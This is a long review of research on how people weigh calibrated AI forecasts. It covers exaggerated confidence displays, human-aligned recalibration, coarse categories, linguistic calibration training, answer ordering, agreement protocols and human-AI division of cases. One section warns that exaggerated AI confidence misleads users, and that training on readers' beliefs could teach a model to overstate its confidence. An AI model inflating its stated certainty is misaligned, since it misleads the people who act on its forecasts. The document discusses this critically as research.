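A better display can correct a misreading, but users may still give the forecast the wrong weight. Suppose an AI says 80% and readers, like the half-mover, move halfway from 50% to whatever they take the forecast to be. If their interpretations average 80% with a standard deviation of 13 points, the same spread as for the word "likely", their final beliefs will average 65% with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Their reliability is then 0.0225 + 0.0042 = 0.0267. A display that everyone reads perfectly removes only the 0.0042, about a sixth of the calibration error, because the rest comes from moving halfway.

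In experiments by Marusich and colleagues, changing the display did little to help. Participants saw the same information as the AI and could have matched its accuracy by copying its answers, but only 34 of the 600 people in the second experiment beat it, whichever chart they saw. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues had passed a test on what an 80% prediction means, but still combined the AI's numbers badly with what they saw in the X-ray.

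## Should an AI's output be shaped to how people respond to it?

If people give a calibrated forecast the wrong weight in every format, designers could change what the AI displays to compensate. Researchers have proposed four ways: exaggerate the AI's confidence, adjust it to the user's own confidence, show a few categories instead of a percentage, or train a language model on the forecasts its readers make. Each has improved people's choices or forecasts in at least one experiment. But most of these experiments focused on choices, and in the one that scored readers' probabilities, readers were told to ignore what they already knew. So it is unclear whether any of the four leaves people calibrated when they use their own beliefs too.

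### Exaggerating confidence to offset under-response

Suppose an AI gives 65% to events that happen 65% of the time. A person who starts at 50% and moves halfway to the AI's forecast ends up at 57.5%. If the AI displayed 80% instead, that person would end up at 65%. This adjustment only works for forecasts between 25% and 75%. For example, the AI would have to display 110% to get the same person to 80%.

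Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, fitted a model of real users to find out how much to exaggerate an AI's confidence. Their 246 participants each answered 32 questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or judging someone's income from census data. Participants marked an answer on a sliding scale between two options, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with its confidence off by about 7 percentage points on average.

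People changed their answers about half of the time, so the researchers modeled a user in two steps. One small neural network predicted whether a person would move at all, and another predicted how far. The inputs included the person's first answer, the advice, and characteristics such as age and sex. The researchers then looked for the display that would lead these simulated users to the best final answers, using this formula for the answer the AI favored:

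displayed log-odds = α × AI's log-odds + β

With α = 1 and β = 0, the score stays as it is. Raising β sets a minimum, so with β = 1 the AI never displays less than 73%. The best-fitting β was large, which suggests that people ignore advice that sounds hesitant.

Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the exaggerated scores on 50 new American participants per task, and accuracy rose more than with the original scores on nearly all the tasks. In a second test with British participants, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. The overall gain in accuracy across both countries was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

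The advice here was much more accurate than the people receiving it, so almost anything that made them follow it more, including exaggeration, would help. In the first round of data collection, people working alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, depending on the task, while the advice in the later test was right 78% to 90% of the time. But in the city experiment by Li and colleagues, the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people, and they gained less from its advice when its confidence was too high.

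The study also can't show whether exaggeration improved calibration. It scores confidence from 0 (undecided) to 1 (certain), counting it as positive when the person is right and negative when they are wrong. Someone who is right 80% of the time and always reports confidence c averages 0.8c − 0.2c = 0.6c, so they score best by claiming certainty every time. Scores rose with exaggerated advice, but they would also have risen if the advice had made people overconfident.

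### When a calibrated score can't lead to the best choice

Most people are more willing to act when they or an AI are more confident. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, call a user rational if they do this consistently. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident should also treat when both are 80% confident. They prove that in infinitely many situations, every such user makes worse choices than they could, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with the true frequency of the outcome.

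This example is a numerical version of a construction from the proof. The table shows how many events happen in each of six groups of 100 cases. A dash marks a combination that never occurs.

| User's own belief | AI says 40% | AI says 50% | AI says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | – | – |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | – |
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The AI is calibrated, since 120 of the 300 events it gives a 40% chance happen, as do 100 of the 200 it gives a 50% chance. The user is calibrated too, since 180 of the 300 events they give a 60% chance happen. A person who has to predict yes or no using either source alone would be right 60% of the time.

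The best policy is to say yes in the three groups where 80 events happen and no in the other three, which is right 80% of the time. But when the AI's forecast is 50%, this policy requires a user to say yes if their initial belief is 50% and no if it is 60%. A user who never becomes less willing to say yes as confidence rises can't follow it. Their best policy is to say yes in all three groups in the bottom row and in the group where their initial belief and the AI's forecast are both 50%, which is right 70% of the time.

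The AI in the example is calibrated on average over all the user's beliefs, but not among the cases where the user holds a particular belief. DeGroot's two forecasters, whose agreement on 25% meant the event was certain, were a more extreme case of the same problem. A Bayesian who knew the table would follow the better policy, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier result that good advice can't hurt a Bayesian. But the paper argues that real users are unlikely to discover a policy that contradicts the ordinary meaning of confidence.

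Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked how common the problem is in 15,063 judgments by 471 people on the same four tasks that Vodrahalli's team used. The higher the AI's score, the more people moved toward yes, whatever they had believed at first. On the city task, the event's frequency almost always rose with both the AI's confidence and the person's initial confidence, and people with AI help distinguished yes cases from no cases better than the AI alone. On the other three tasks, the frequency often didn't rise this way, and people with AI help did no better than the AI alone. This pattern fits the theory, but the comparison covers only four tasks, which also differ in other ways.

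### Aligning the AI's confidence with the user's

The paper's remedy is to make the AI's confidence fit the user's. Let h be the user's confidence and b the AI's. The two are aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′:

P(event | h, b) ≤ P(event | h′, b′)

Under this condition, if both the user and the AI are at least as confident in one group of cases as in another, the event must be at least as frequent in the first group. The example breaks the condition badly, because when the AI's forecast is 50%, the frequency drops from 80% to 20% as the user's belief rises from 50% to 60%. A second theorem covers a looser version of the condition that allows violations up to a size α. If a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, some consistent policy scores within 2.5α points per decision of the best possible policy.

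One way to achieve alignment is to recalibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, a user who starts at 60% would now see 80%, 20% and 80% where the AI used to show 40%, 50% and 80%. The new number takes the user's opinion into account, so the user could adopt it and be calibrated. This is an automatic version of DeGroot's suggestion to tell the expert system everything you know.

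However, alignment guarantees only that a good policy exists, and people may not use it. For example, a user at 60% who treated the new 80% as independent evidence and multiplied the odds would reach 86%. This would count their own opinion twice, because the 80% already reflects it.

### A card game with a perfectly calibrated AI

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea on 703 people with a 24-round card game. In each round, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, stated their confidence that a randomly picked card would be red, and guessed its color. They then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red, given as a percentage, and could revise both answers. A correct final guess won a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point.

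The AI was calibrated by design. For each percentage it displayed, half of the piles had a higher percentage of red cards and half had a lower one, by the same amount. The researchers varied the alignment by controlling which cards people saw. In the low-alignment group, they skewed the visible cards toward the AI's figure, so a pile redder than that figure looked less red than it was. Another group saw a fair sample, and a third saw one skewed away from the AI's figure.

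When people's first guess did not match the pile's majority color, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it in their final guess more often than those in the low-alignment group, by at least 15 percentage points.

The theorem doesn't explain a gap of this size. The researchers calculated how well the best consistent policy would have done in each group and found barely any difference. A simpler explanation is that skewing the cards toward the AI's figure made the participants and the AI wrong together. An AI that agrees with a wrong first guess can't correct it, and the better-aligned groups had more rounds in which the first guess and the AI disagreed.

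A fourth group tested the proposal more directly because the researchers changed the AI's percentages rather than the cards. These people saw cards skewed as in the low-alignment group, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's percentages separately for four levels of user confidence, using data from 302 of the participants. Recalibration cut the largest violation of alignment from 20 points to 12. It raised the share of correct final guesses by only about 2 points, and the evidence for a gain after a wrong first guess was weak.

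The researchers recorded initial beliefs, forecasts, final beliefs and outcomes, which is enough to measure whether users ended up calibrated, but their analysis focuses on guesses. The data are public, so others could still do the calculation.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Alignment should also make an AI easier to learn to use. In the card game, the researchers sorted people's confidence into four levels, and the AI displayed 12 different percentages. Without alignment, a user would have to learn the right choice for each of the 48 combinations. With perfect alignment, they would only have to learn, for each of the four confidence levels, how high the AI's percentage must be before they say yes.

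*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) puts this in terms of regret, the payoff a learner loses over T decisions compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With H levels of user confidence and B levels of AI confidence, any learner can face a situation in which regret grows in proportion to √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on how many confidence levels the AI can display.

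The researchers tested this by running learning algorithms on records from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that assumed alignment had lower loss than one that didn't, except on the income task. They did better even for the card game's low-alignment group, because they need only a weaker condition, which is that at each level of the user's confidence, the event becomes more frequent as the AI's score rises.

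These results show that alignment simplifies the learning problem, but they don't show that people solve it. The theory also assumes that users see every outcome, but a lender who refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Showing fewer categories

Replacing "60%" with "above 50%" discards information, so it can't help a Bayesian, but it can help someone who misuses the percentage. Suppose a loan officer puts the chance of repayment at 40%, the AI says 60%, and the AI's forecast already reflects everything the officer knows. The officer should then believe 60% and approve the loan. But an officer who treats the forecast as new evidence and gives it half weight on the log-odds scale reaches only 45% and refuses. Now suppose the officer sees only "above 50%" and knows that 80% of applicants with that label repay. Giving this evidence the same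 half weight, the officer reaches 57% and approves.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Calibrated Coarsening*. They prove that if a designer knew the user's opinion of each case, a two-category message with the right cut-off would always work better than the percentage for a user who departs from Bayes' rule. Designers usually don't know it, so the paper recommends the cut-off that suits someone with only the AI's forecast. For loans, that is 50% if wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally costly, and 80% if a bad loan loses four times what a good one earns.

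This cut-off is close to the best one if moving it slightly would not change many people's willingness to follow the message, and if the cases where people follow the message resemble the cases where they don't. The second condition always holds when the user knows nothing the AI doesn't.

In the experiment, 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience judged real applications whose repayment outcomes the researchers knew. The researchers converted the AI's score for each applicant into a probability of repayment that should be roughly calibrated. The specialists judged ten applications under each of five conditions, stating a probability of repayment and then approving or refusing the loan. They earned ten cents for each correct decision.

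| What the specialist saw besides the application | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's percentage | 69.8% |
| Whether the percentage was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cut-off, which the theory recommended, did better than the percentage by 4 points, or by about 3 after adjusting for differences between applications. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with it. The other two cut-offs were no better than having no AI.

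Even with the best display, people were right much less often than the AI, which would have been right 82% of the time on its own. The specialists had nothing to add because the AI had all the information on the application. As with exaggerated confidence, a display that made people defer to the AI could only help. Dreyfuss and Hoong also report a contrary result from a 2025 study by Agarwal and co-authors, in which grouping an AI's scores into categories didn't help people check facts.

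Categories are less attractive if the aim is an accurate belief rather than a single decision. Suppose a calibrated AI's forecasts are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Someone who adopts the percentages has a Brier score of 0.167 (lower is better). Someone who sees only "above 50%" or "below 50%" can do no better than to say 75% or 25%, which scores 0.1875. Someone who sees the percentages but moves only halfway from 50% toward them also scores 0.1875. So even a reader who interprets the verdict perfectly is no more accurate than one who underreacts to the percentage. Real readers don't interpret verdicts perfectly, and in the age-judgment experiment by Kovach and colleagues, most people left their beliefs unchanged after receiving one.

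### Training a model on its readers' forecasts

A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, each with its own degree of doubt, so there is no single score to adjust. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a language model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if its text lets that reader give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions. This is close to the standard for a calibrated user, because it compares the reader's beliefs with the right answers.

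The training works as follows:

1. The researchers take a trivia question with a known answer, and a language model turns it into an open request, such as a request for a paragraph on the topic.
2. The model they want to train writes many paragraphs in response. A second model merges them into one, with statements of confidence that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the merged paragraph names it with about 90% confidence.
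3. The researchers train the first model to write merged paragraphs of this kind directly.
4. The model writes a new paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to answer the original trivia question. One part of the simulated reader lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and another gives each a probability.
5. The model receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gave to the right answer. Steps 4 and 5 repeat many times.

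The logarithmic reward penalizes text that makes the reader overconfident. Suppose the model's favorite answer is right 60% of the time and a second answer is right the other 40%. Text that leads the reader to assign them 60% and 40% gets an average reward of −0.67, while text that leads the reader to assign them 99% and 1% gets −1.85.

The researchers applied this to Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, and compared the result with a version they had trained for factual accuracy. Readers of the linguistically calibrated model had a clearly lower calibration error, and the answers they thought most likely were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on trivia, quiz-show, science and biomedical questions. The training also improved the calibration of the model's claims in biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on. Readers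 of the linguistically calibrated model were about as well calibrated as GPT-4's, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

Simulated readers stood in for people throughout training, so the model could have learned to write in ways that work only for a machine. This doesn't seem to have happened, because the human results on trivia closely matched the simulated ones. But the model often stated its confidence as a percentage, which made the test easier. Band and colleagues leave open how well a simulated reader would predict people's interpretation of vaguer phrases. Petridis and colleagues found in 2026 that the strongest models they tested use such phrases fairly consistently, so the problem is no longer mainly on the model's side. Readers still disagree about what the phrases mean, and a single simulated reader would miss that disagreement.

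The larger limitation is that the researchers told human readers to ignore their own knowledge when giving probabilities. That removes the step where people go wrong most often, combining a forecast with what they already believe. Steyvers and colleagues gave no such instruction in their experiment, which found that wording matched to a model's internal confidence improved people's calibration. But their participants knew little about the questions, so the experiment isn't much of a test of that step either.

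### Do altered outputs mislead?

Exaggerated confidence misleads anyone who believes it. If an AI forecasts 80% for events that happen 65% of the time, a user who adopts that forecast ends up 15 points too high, and so does a colleague who later reads the number and believes it. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their AI can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

A realigned score can still be calibrated. In the example, when a user whose own estimate is 60% sees a score of 20%, the event happens in 20% of such cases. The score could still look odd, because two doctors with different first impressions of the same patient would see different percentages. Designers would have to explain that the number takes the doctor's own opinion into account.

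A category can be true, but it leaves out the exact probability, and whoever sets the cut-off can take advantage of that. A lender that wants more approvals could set it at 30% so that specialists often see "yes". The loan specialists partly adjusted for this, approving fewer applicants after a "yes" at a low cut-off than after one at a high cut-off. The cut-off also reflects one judgment about how bad each kind of error is. A doctor who would treat at a 25% chance of disease gets little help from being told only whether the chance is above 50%.

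Whether reader-based training produces honest text depends on how the reader responds to stated confidence. The simulated reader took it roughly at face value, so the model got the most reward by stating its confidence accurately. If the simulated reader had moved only halfway toward each claim, as many people do, the same reward would have taught the model to exaggerate. A designer who trains on real users' beliefs could therefore teach a model to overstate its confidence without intending to.

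### Do users adapt to the adjustment?

The participants who saw exaggerated confidence didn't find out whether individual answers were right, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. With feedback, people can learn to correct confidence scores, as Li and Steyvers found with an AI whose errors were easy to spot. Users who work out that 80% means 65% gain nothing from the exaggeration. Until then, they see more confident mistakes, and in an experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five such mistakes lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. Exaggerated confidence might also make users more extreme when they later work alone, since the cautious display that improved novices' calibration seems to have worked by making them less confident in general.

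Realigned scores can also go out of date, because they depend on a record of what users believed before seeing the AI, and working with an AI changes those beliefs. In the income experiment, people's confidence in their own answers drifted toward the AI's average, so a correction based on their earlier confidence would no longer fit. A simulated reader that imitates how people used to read can go out of date in the same way.

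Of the four approaches, categories are the most likely to keep working as users gain experience. "Above 50%" means the same thing after a thousand cases as after one, and it contains no distortion for users to discover. Experienced users may still do better with percentages, because someone who has learned to use them properly loses information when a designer replaces them with two categories.

### Can one adjustment fit users who differ?

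Suppose half of an AI's users adopt its forecasts, while the other half start at 50% and move only halfway to the forecast. For events that happen 65% of the time, displaying 65% leaves the first group with no error and the second 7.5 points too low, for an average squared calibration error (reliability) of 0.0028. Displaying 80% corrects the second group but puts the first 15 points too high, raising the average error to 0.0113. The best single display is 68%, which lowers the average error to 0.00225. Even a designer who knows exactly how both groups behave can therefore remove only a fifth of the error with a single adjustment.

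Real users differ at least this much. About a third of the Danish doctors hardly changed their judgments after seeing an AI's result. Among the loan specialists, men gained almost four times as much from AI help as women, although the two groups did equally well without it.

Dreyfuss and Hoong tried to solve this by choosing a display for each person based on their past decisions. Their statistical model would give about 45% of the specialists a display other than the 50% cut-off, and it predicts that this would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 points. That prediction comes from the experiment's own data, in which each specialist judged only ten applications per condition. Over ten decisions, luck alone typically moves a person's accuracy by about 14 points, so the model has to rely heavily on what specialists have in common.

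Realignment adapts to each user's stated confidence, but the card experiment pooled everyone who reported the same level. A report of 90% led to the same correction whether the player was overconfident or careful. Telling such players apart would take a long record for each person. That is feasible for a radiologist who reads thousands of X-rays and learns how the patients fared, but not for someone who asks a chatbot about a single medical decision.

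## Which ways of consulting an AI improve the final estimate?

Designers can also change how people consult the AI without changing its forecast. They can decide who answers first, make people stop and think, have the user and the AI exchange estimates, or divide the cases between them. None of these steps has reliably taught people to weigh a forecast well. The most dependable gains in accuracy come from procedures that do some of the weighing for people.

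### Before or after seeing the AI?

People who form their own answer before seeing an AI's advice are harder to sway. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful. Answering first didn't slow them down.

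In a randomized experiment, *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less susceptible to bad advice. The researchers warn that people may also grow attached to their first answer and reject good advice, but the experiment didn't measure attachment or any other mechanism.

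*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result in favor of answering before seeing the AI's advice. Some physicians saw the advice together with the clinical information, some saw it after making a first diagnosis, and some had no AI. Those without AI did worst on accuracy and calibration. Those who diagnosed first did best, and they had studied the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling right advice from wrong. In research on diagnosis, though, calibration often means only that doctors are more confident when they are right, which is a weaker test than comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies.

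Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no clear overall difference between seeing an AI's opinion before answering and seeing it afterward. Seventy US physicians worked through written cases with a customized GPT-4, and graders scored their answers on a rubric that didn't involve probabilities. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a gap that chance could explain. On final diagnoses and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher. Physicians using only ordinary references scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. Answering first helps less when an AI is that much better than its users, because there are fewer bad suggestions to resist.

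In the transcripts, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyze the case independently before looking at those answers, but the answers still seemed to influence its analysis. A physician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would have been counting their own opinion twice. The obvious fix is to give the AI the facts of the case and withhold the conclusion until it has answered, but then its answer can't take into account any hunch the user can't put into words.

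*Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) suggests that people start clinging to their own view before they record an estimate. Students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group knew each food, gave an estimate, then saw five other people's estimates and gave a final answer. The other group saw six people's estimates for an unnamed food, such as "food D".

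| Estimate | Average error, in calories |
|---|---|
| First estimate of students who knew the food | 91 |
| Their final estimate, after seeing five others | 76 |
| Estimate of students who didn't know the food | 66 |
| Simple average of the six numbers available | 55 |

Students who knew the food kept their first answer unchanged in over half of the cases. In a second study, the researchers did not ask for a first estimate, and the errors were almost the same (76 and 66). Knowing the food was enough to make people favor the numbers near their own guess, so a designer can't remove people's initial opinion just by not asking for it.

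Hiding the question works here because each student's own guess was no more accurate than a stranger's. Hiding it from a doctor would throw away whatever the doctor knows about the patient. A less drastic method is to have people answer as if they were someone else. In a companion paper, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that participants who took another person's perspective weighted the available opinions more evenly and were more accurate. Both papers used human advisers and mainly measured the size of the error.

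People who answer first can still move a long way toward an AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own assessments gave the AI's assessment an average weight of 0.51, and they relied on it more under time pressure. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a single AI recommendation a weight of 0.55 or 0.65, depending on which system it came from. When they saw both recommendations, they kept about a third of the weight on their own forecast. These weights are higher than the 0.37 that Bailey and colleagues found for neutrally described advisers, but they don't measure calibration.

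An initial estimate is also useful for combining the user's opinion with the AI's by a rule, however making that estimate affects the user. Any such procedure works best with the estimate the user made before seeing the forecast, because a later estimate already mixes the two opinions.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, such as having people answer first or delaying the AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and co-authors tested three such designs on 199 people and found that they reduced acceptance of the AI's wrong suggestions more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that people already inclined to reason things through gained the most.

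Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews several, including one in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed there to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The review also describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. If that is right, designers should make the AI's answers easier to check instead of slower to accept.

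These experiments count accepting advice that turns out to be wrong as a failure, which is misleading when the forecast is calibrated. A pause can help users who have private information they hadn't thought to use. But it can lead users who have none, like the half-mover, to give more weight to an opinion that deserves no weight. Ming's Socratic chatbot withheld the forecast altogether, and people who would otherwise have adopted it did no better than people without AI.

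### Trading estimates until they agree

A user and an AI could also keep exchanging probabilities until they agree. The idea goes back to a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two rational people start with the same prior beliefs and then see different evidence. If each knows the other's current probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, the two probabilities must be equal, because a lasting difference would be evidence that one of them had not yet used.

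Suppose the base rate is 50%, the AI's evidence supports 80%, and the user's independent evidence supports 60%. The AI forecasts 80%, and the user combines the two and replies 86%. The AI can infer from this reply that the user's evidence multiplied the odds by 1.5, even though the user never described it, so the AI also moves to 86%.

A person and an AI can agree on a forecast without having pooled everything they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, the person sees one and the AI sees the other, and both forecast whether the coins match. Each says 50%, which is calibrated but no more informative than a forecast made without seeing either coin. If they told each other what they saw, they would know the answer.

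Aumann's theorem assumes far more rationality than people have. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces that assumption with a condition on track records called conversation calibration. For example, among all conversations in which the AI's third message is 70% and the user has just said 60%, the event must happen 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and the user must meet the matching condition on their own turns. The two sides don't need to share a prior, and neither has to reason about the whole conversation. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically.

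The condition forces agreement because the forecast improves whenever the two sides disagree substantially. If one side's new number is calibrated given the other's last number, the average squared error falls by exactly the average squared gap between the two. So if the two numbers differ by more than ε, the error falls by more than ε². The error is always between 0 and 1, so large gaps can't persist for many rounds. The theorem is that on all but a fraction δ of occasions, the two sides come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) messages, and both end up more accurate than either was at the start.

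This guarantee is weak for a busy doctor. Getting within 5 points on 90% of occasions could take up to 1/(0.05² × 0.1) = 4,000 messages, though that is the worst case and real conversations might settle after three or four. Collina and colleagues also describe a version in which each side names only the action it would take, such as a treatment. The bound for that version is 1/(εδ), or 200 messages at the same tolerances, with ε now measured in payoff.

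Collina and colleagues show how to convert any model so that it meets its half of the calibration condition whoever it is talking to. The harder part is getting the user to meet theirs. Suppose a user starts at 50% and moves halfway to the AI's forecast, so they reply 65% whenever it says 80%. They miss the condition by 15 points, because those events happen 80% of the time. A converted AI would learn this and stay at 80%. If the user then moved halfway again on each turn, they would go from 65% to 72.5% and then to about 76%, which would improve their estimate. A user who treated each repetition as fresh evidence would instead go past 80%.

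Nobody seems to have tested which of these things people do. The paper by Collina and colleagues is entirely theoretical. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) proposes a related protocol, in which the two sides exchange sets of candidate answers, and makes no assumptions about how the human responds. The closest human data come from *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), in which people reported their beliefs repeatedly while an AI tried to change their minds. The topics were subjective propositions, so there were no outcomes to score the beliefs against.

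### Dividing the cases between people and the AI

An organization can choose which cases people see instead of improving how they use a forecast. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) develops a way to work out the best division of cases from a single curve. In the radiology experiment, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on, the best policy left many cases to the AI alone.

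The curve V(x) gives the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI forecast of x. An AI that acts on its forecast is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone when V(x) is below that figure, and a person should decide when it is above. A Bayesian user's V(x) would never be below it, because they could always follow the forecast.

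Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve with 1,501 Americans, who each judged 30 factual statements drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants saw an AI's probability that the statement was true, could search the web, and then gave their own probability. They were paid under a proper scoring rule. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had recalibrated its probabilities against the database. Participants had to correctly answer a question about what it meant for the AI's probabilities to be calibrated.

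| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the AI's number is right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People with the AI did better than the AI alone when it was unsure, and worse when its forecast was below 33% or above 69%. Overall they performed almost equally, at 73.5% for people with the AI and 73.3% for the AI alone.

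The curve is also convex, or U-shaped, so replacing separate forecasts with their average makes people less accurate. If the AI shows 24% for one statement and 81% for another, people are right 76% of the time on average. If it shows the average, about 52%, for both, they are right about 63% of the time. So when a person decides a case, the AI should show its exact forecast.

### Were the fact-checkers calibrated?

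This experiment is one of the few that checked participants' final probabilities against the truth after they had seen a calibrated forecast. Their answers were too extreme, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false. Squaring those gaps gives reliability terms of 0.084 and 0.026, compared with the half-mover's 0.0225. Participants who hadn't looked anything up were the worst calibrated.

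Faulty labels explain some of this. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the statements, they disagreed with the database on three and couldn't settle another three. But an error rate of around 6% can't account for gaps of 16 and 29 points.

These participants were too sure of their final answers even though, on the whole, they had moved too little toward the AI's forecast. Giving one's own evidence too much weight can cause both errors. To test this, the researchers compared participants' answers with and without the forecast and estimated how they combined it with their own evidence. In the Grether equation, participants gave the AI's forecast a weight of 0.8 and their own evidence a weight of 1.6. A Bayesian with independent evidence would give both a weight of 1.

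Suppose the base rate is 50%, a person's own evidence supports 30%, and the AI says 80%. The correct combined estimate is 63%, so the answer should be "true". The participants' weights give 44%, which leads to "false". Correcting only the excess weight on their own evidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2. Correcting only the low weight on the AI would have raised it by 0.1 points. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone updates by the same rule.

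The radiologists looked different, giving the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves a little under 0.9. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. But part of the contrast comes from the method. The fact-checking analysis treats a person's own evidence as calibrated before measuring its weight. When the radiology team did the same, the radiologists' weights became 0.60 on the AI and 0.64 on themselves. Measured this way, both groups gave the AI too little weight, but only the amateurs gave themselves too much.

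People also worked less when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Seeing the AI's forecasts reduced the accuracy of people's own evidence by only about 0.1 points overall, though by 2.7 points on statements the AI was confident were false.

### Does helping people add anything?

The first stage produced a forecast of how accurate each of five policies would be. In a second stage, new participants made 80,000 judgments under those policies.

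| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People judge everything and see the AI's forecast | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People judge everything and see 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest alone | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people judge the rest with its forecast | 75.1% | 74.9% |

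The AI's forecasts clearly helped people who judged every case. But when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest, showing them its forecasts added 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Forecasts near 50% give people little information. The best policy still beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people contributed something, mostly by looking things up.

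The expected figures were all within 1.6 points of the results. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see, and the largest error shows where this assumption fails. Without the AI, people did better than expected, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easier for them.

The 2026 revision replaced GPT-4o's forecasts with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which can search the web, and kept the same human curve. Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. If people judged every statement with Sol's forecasts in view, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than Sol's alone.

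These results are calculations, not new experiments, and they probably overstate how well people would do, because the statements that a strong model with web access still has trouble with may be harder for people than those GPT-4o had trouble with. The team also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol's true accuracy is probably well above 86.4%.

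Like the radiology policy, this division of labor improves decisions but doesn't make anyone calibrated. When the researchers aimed for probabilities close to the truth instead of correct choices, showing the exact forecast was again the best way to inform people.

### Letting a rule combine the answers

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scheme that keeps a person involved in every decision. One person and an AI independently answer yes or no. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. Neither person sees the AI's answer before giving their own, so nobody has to weigh its advice.

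Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is. If their errors are independent, the tree is right with probability:

hm + h²(1 − m) + (1 − h)mh

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the machine is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. If each person is right 70% of the time (h) and the machine 80% (m), the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the machine alone and 78.4% for a majority vote of three people. The tree would consult 1.38 people on average, and the vote 2.42 if a third person is called only to break ties.

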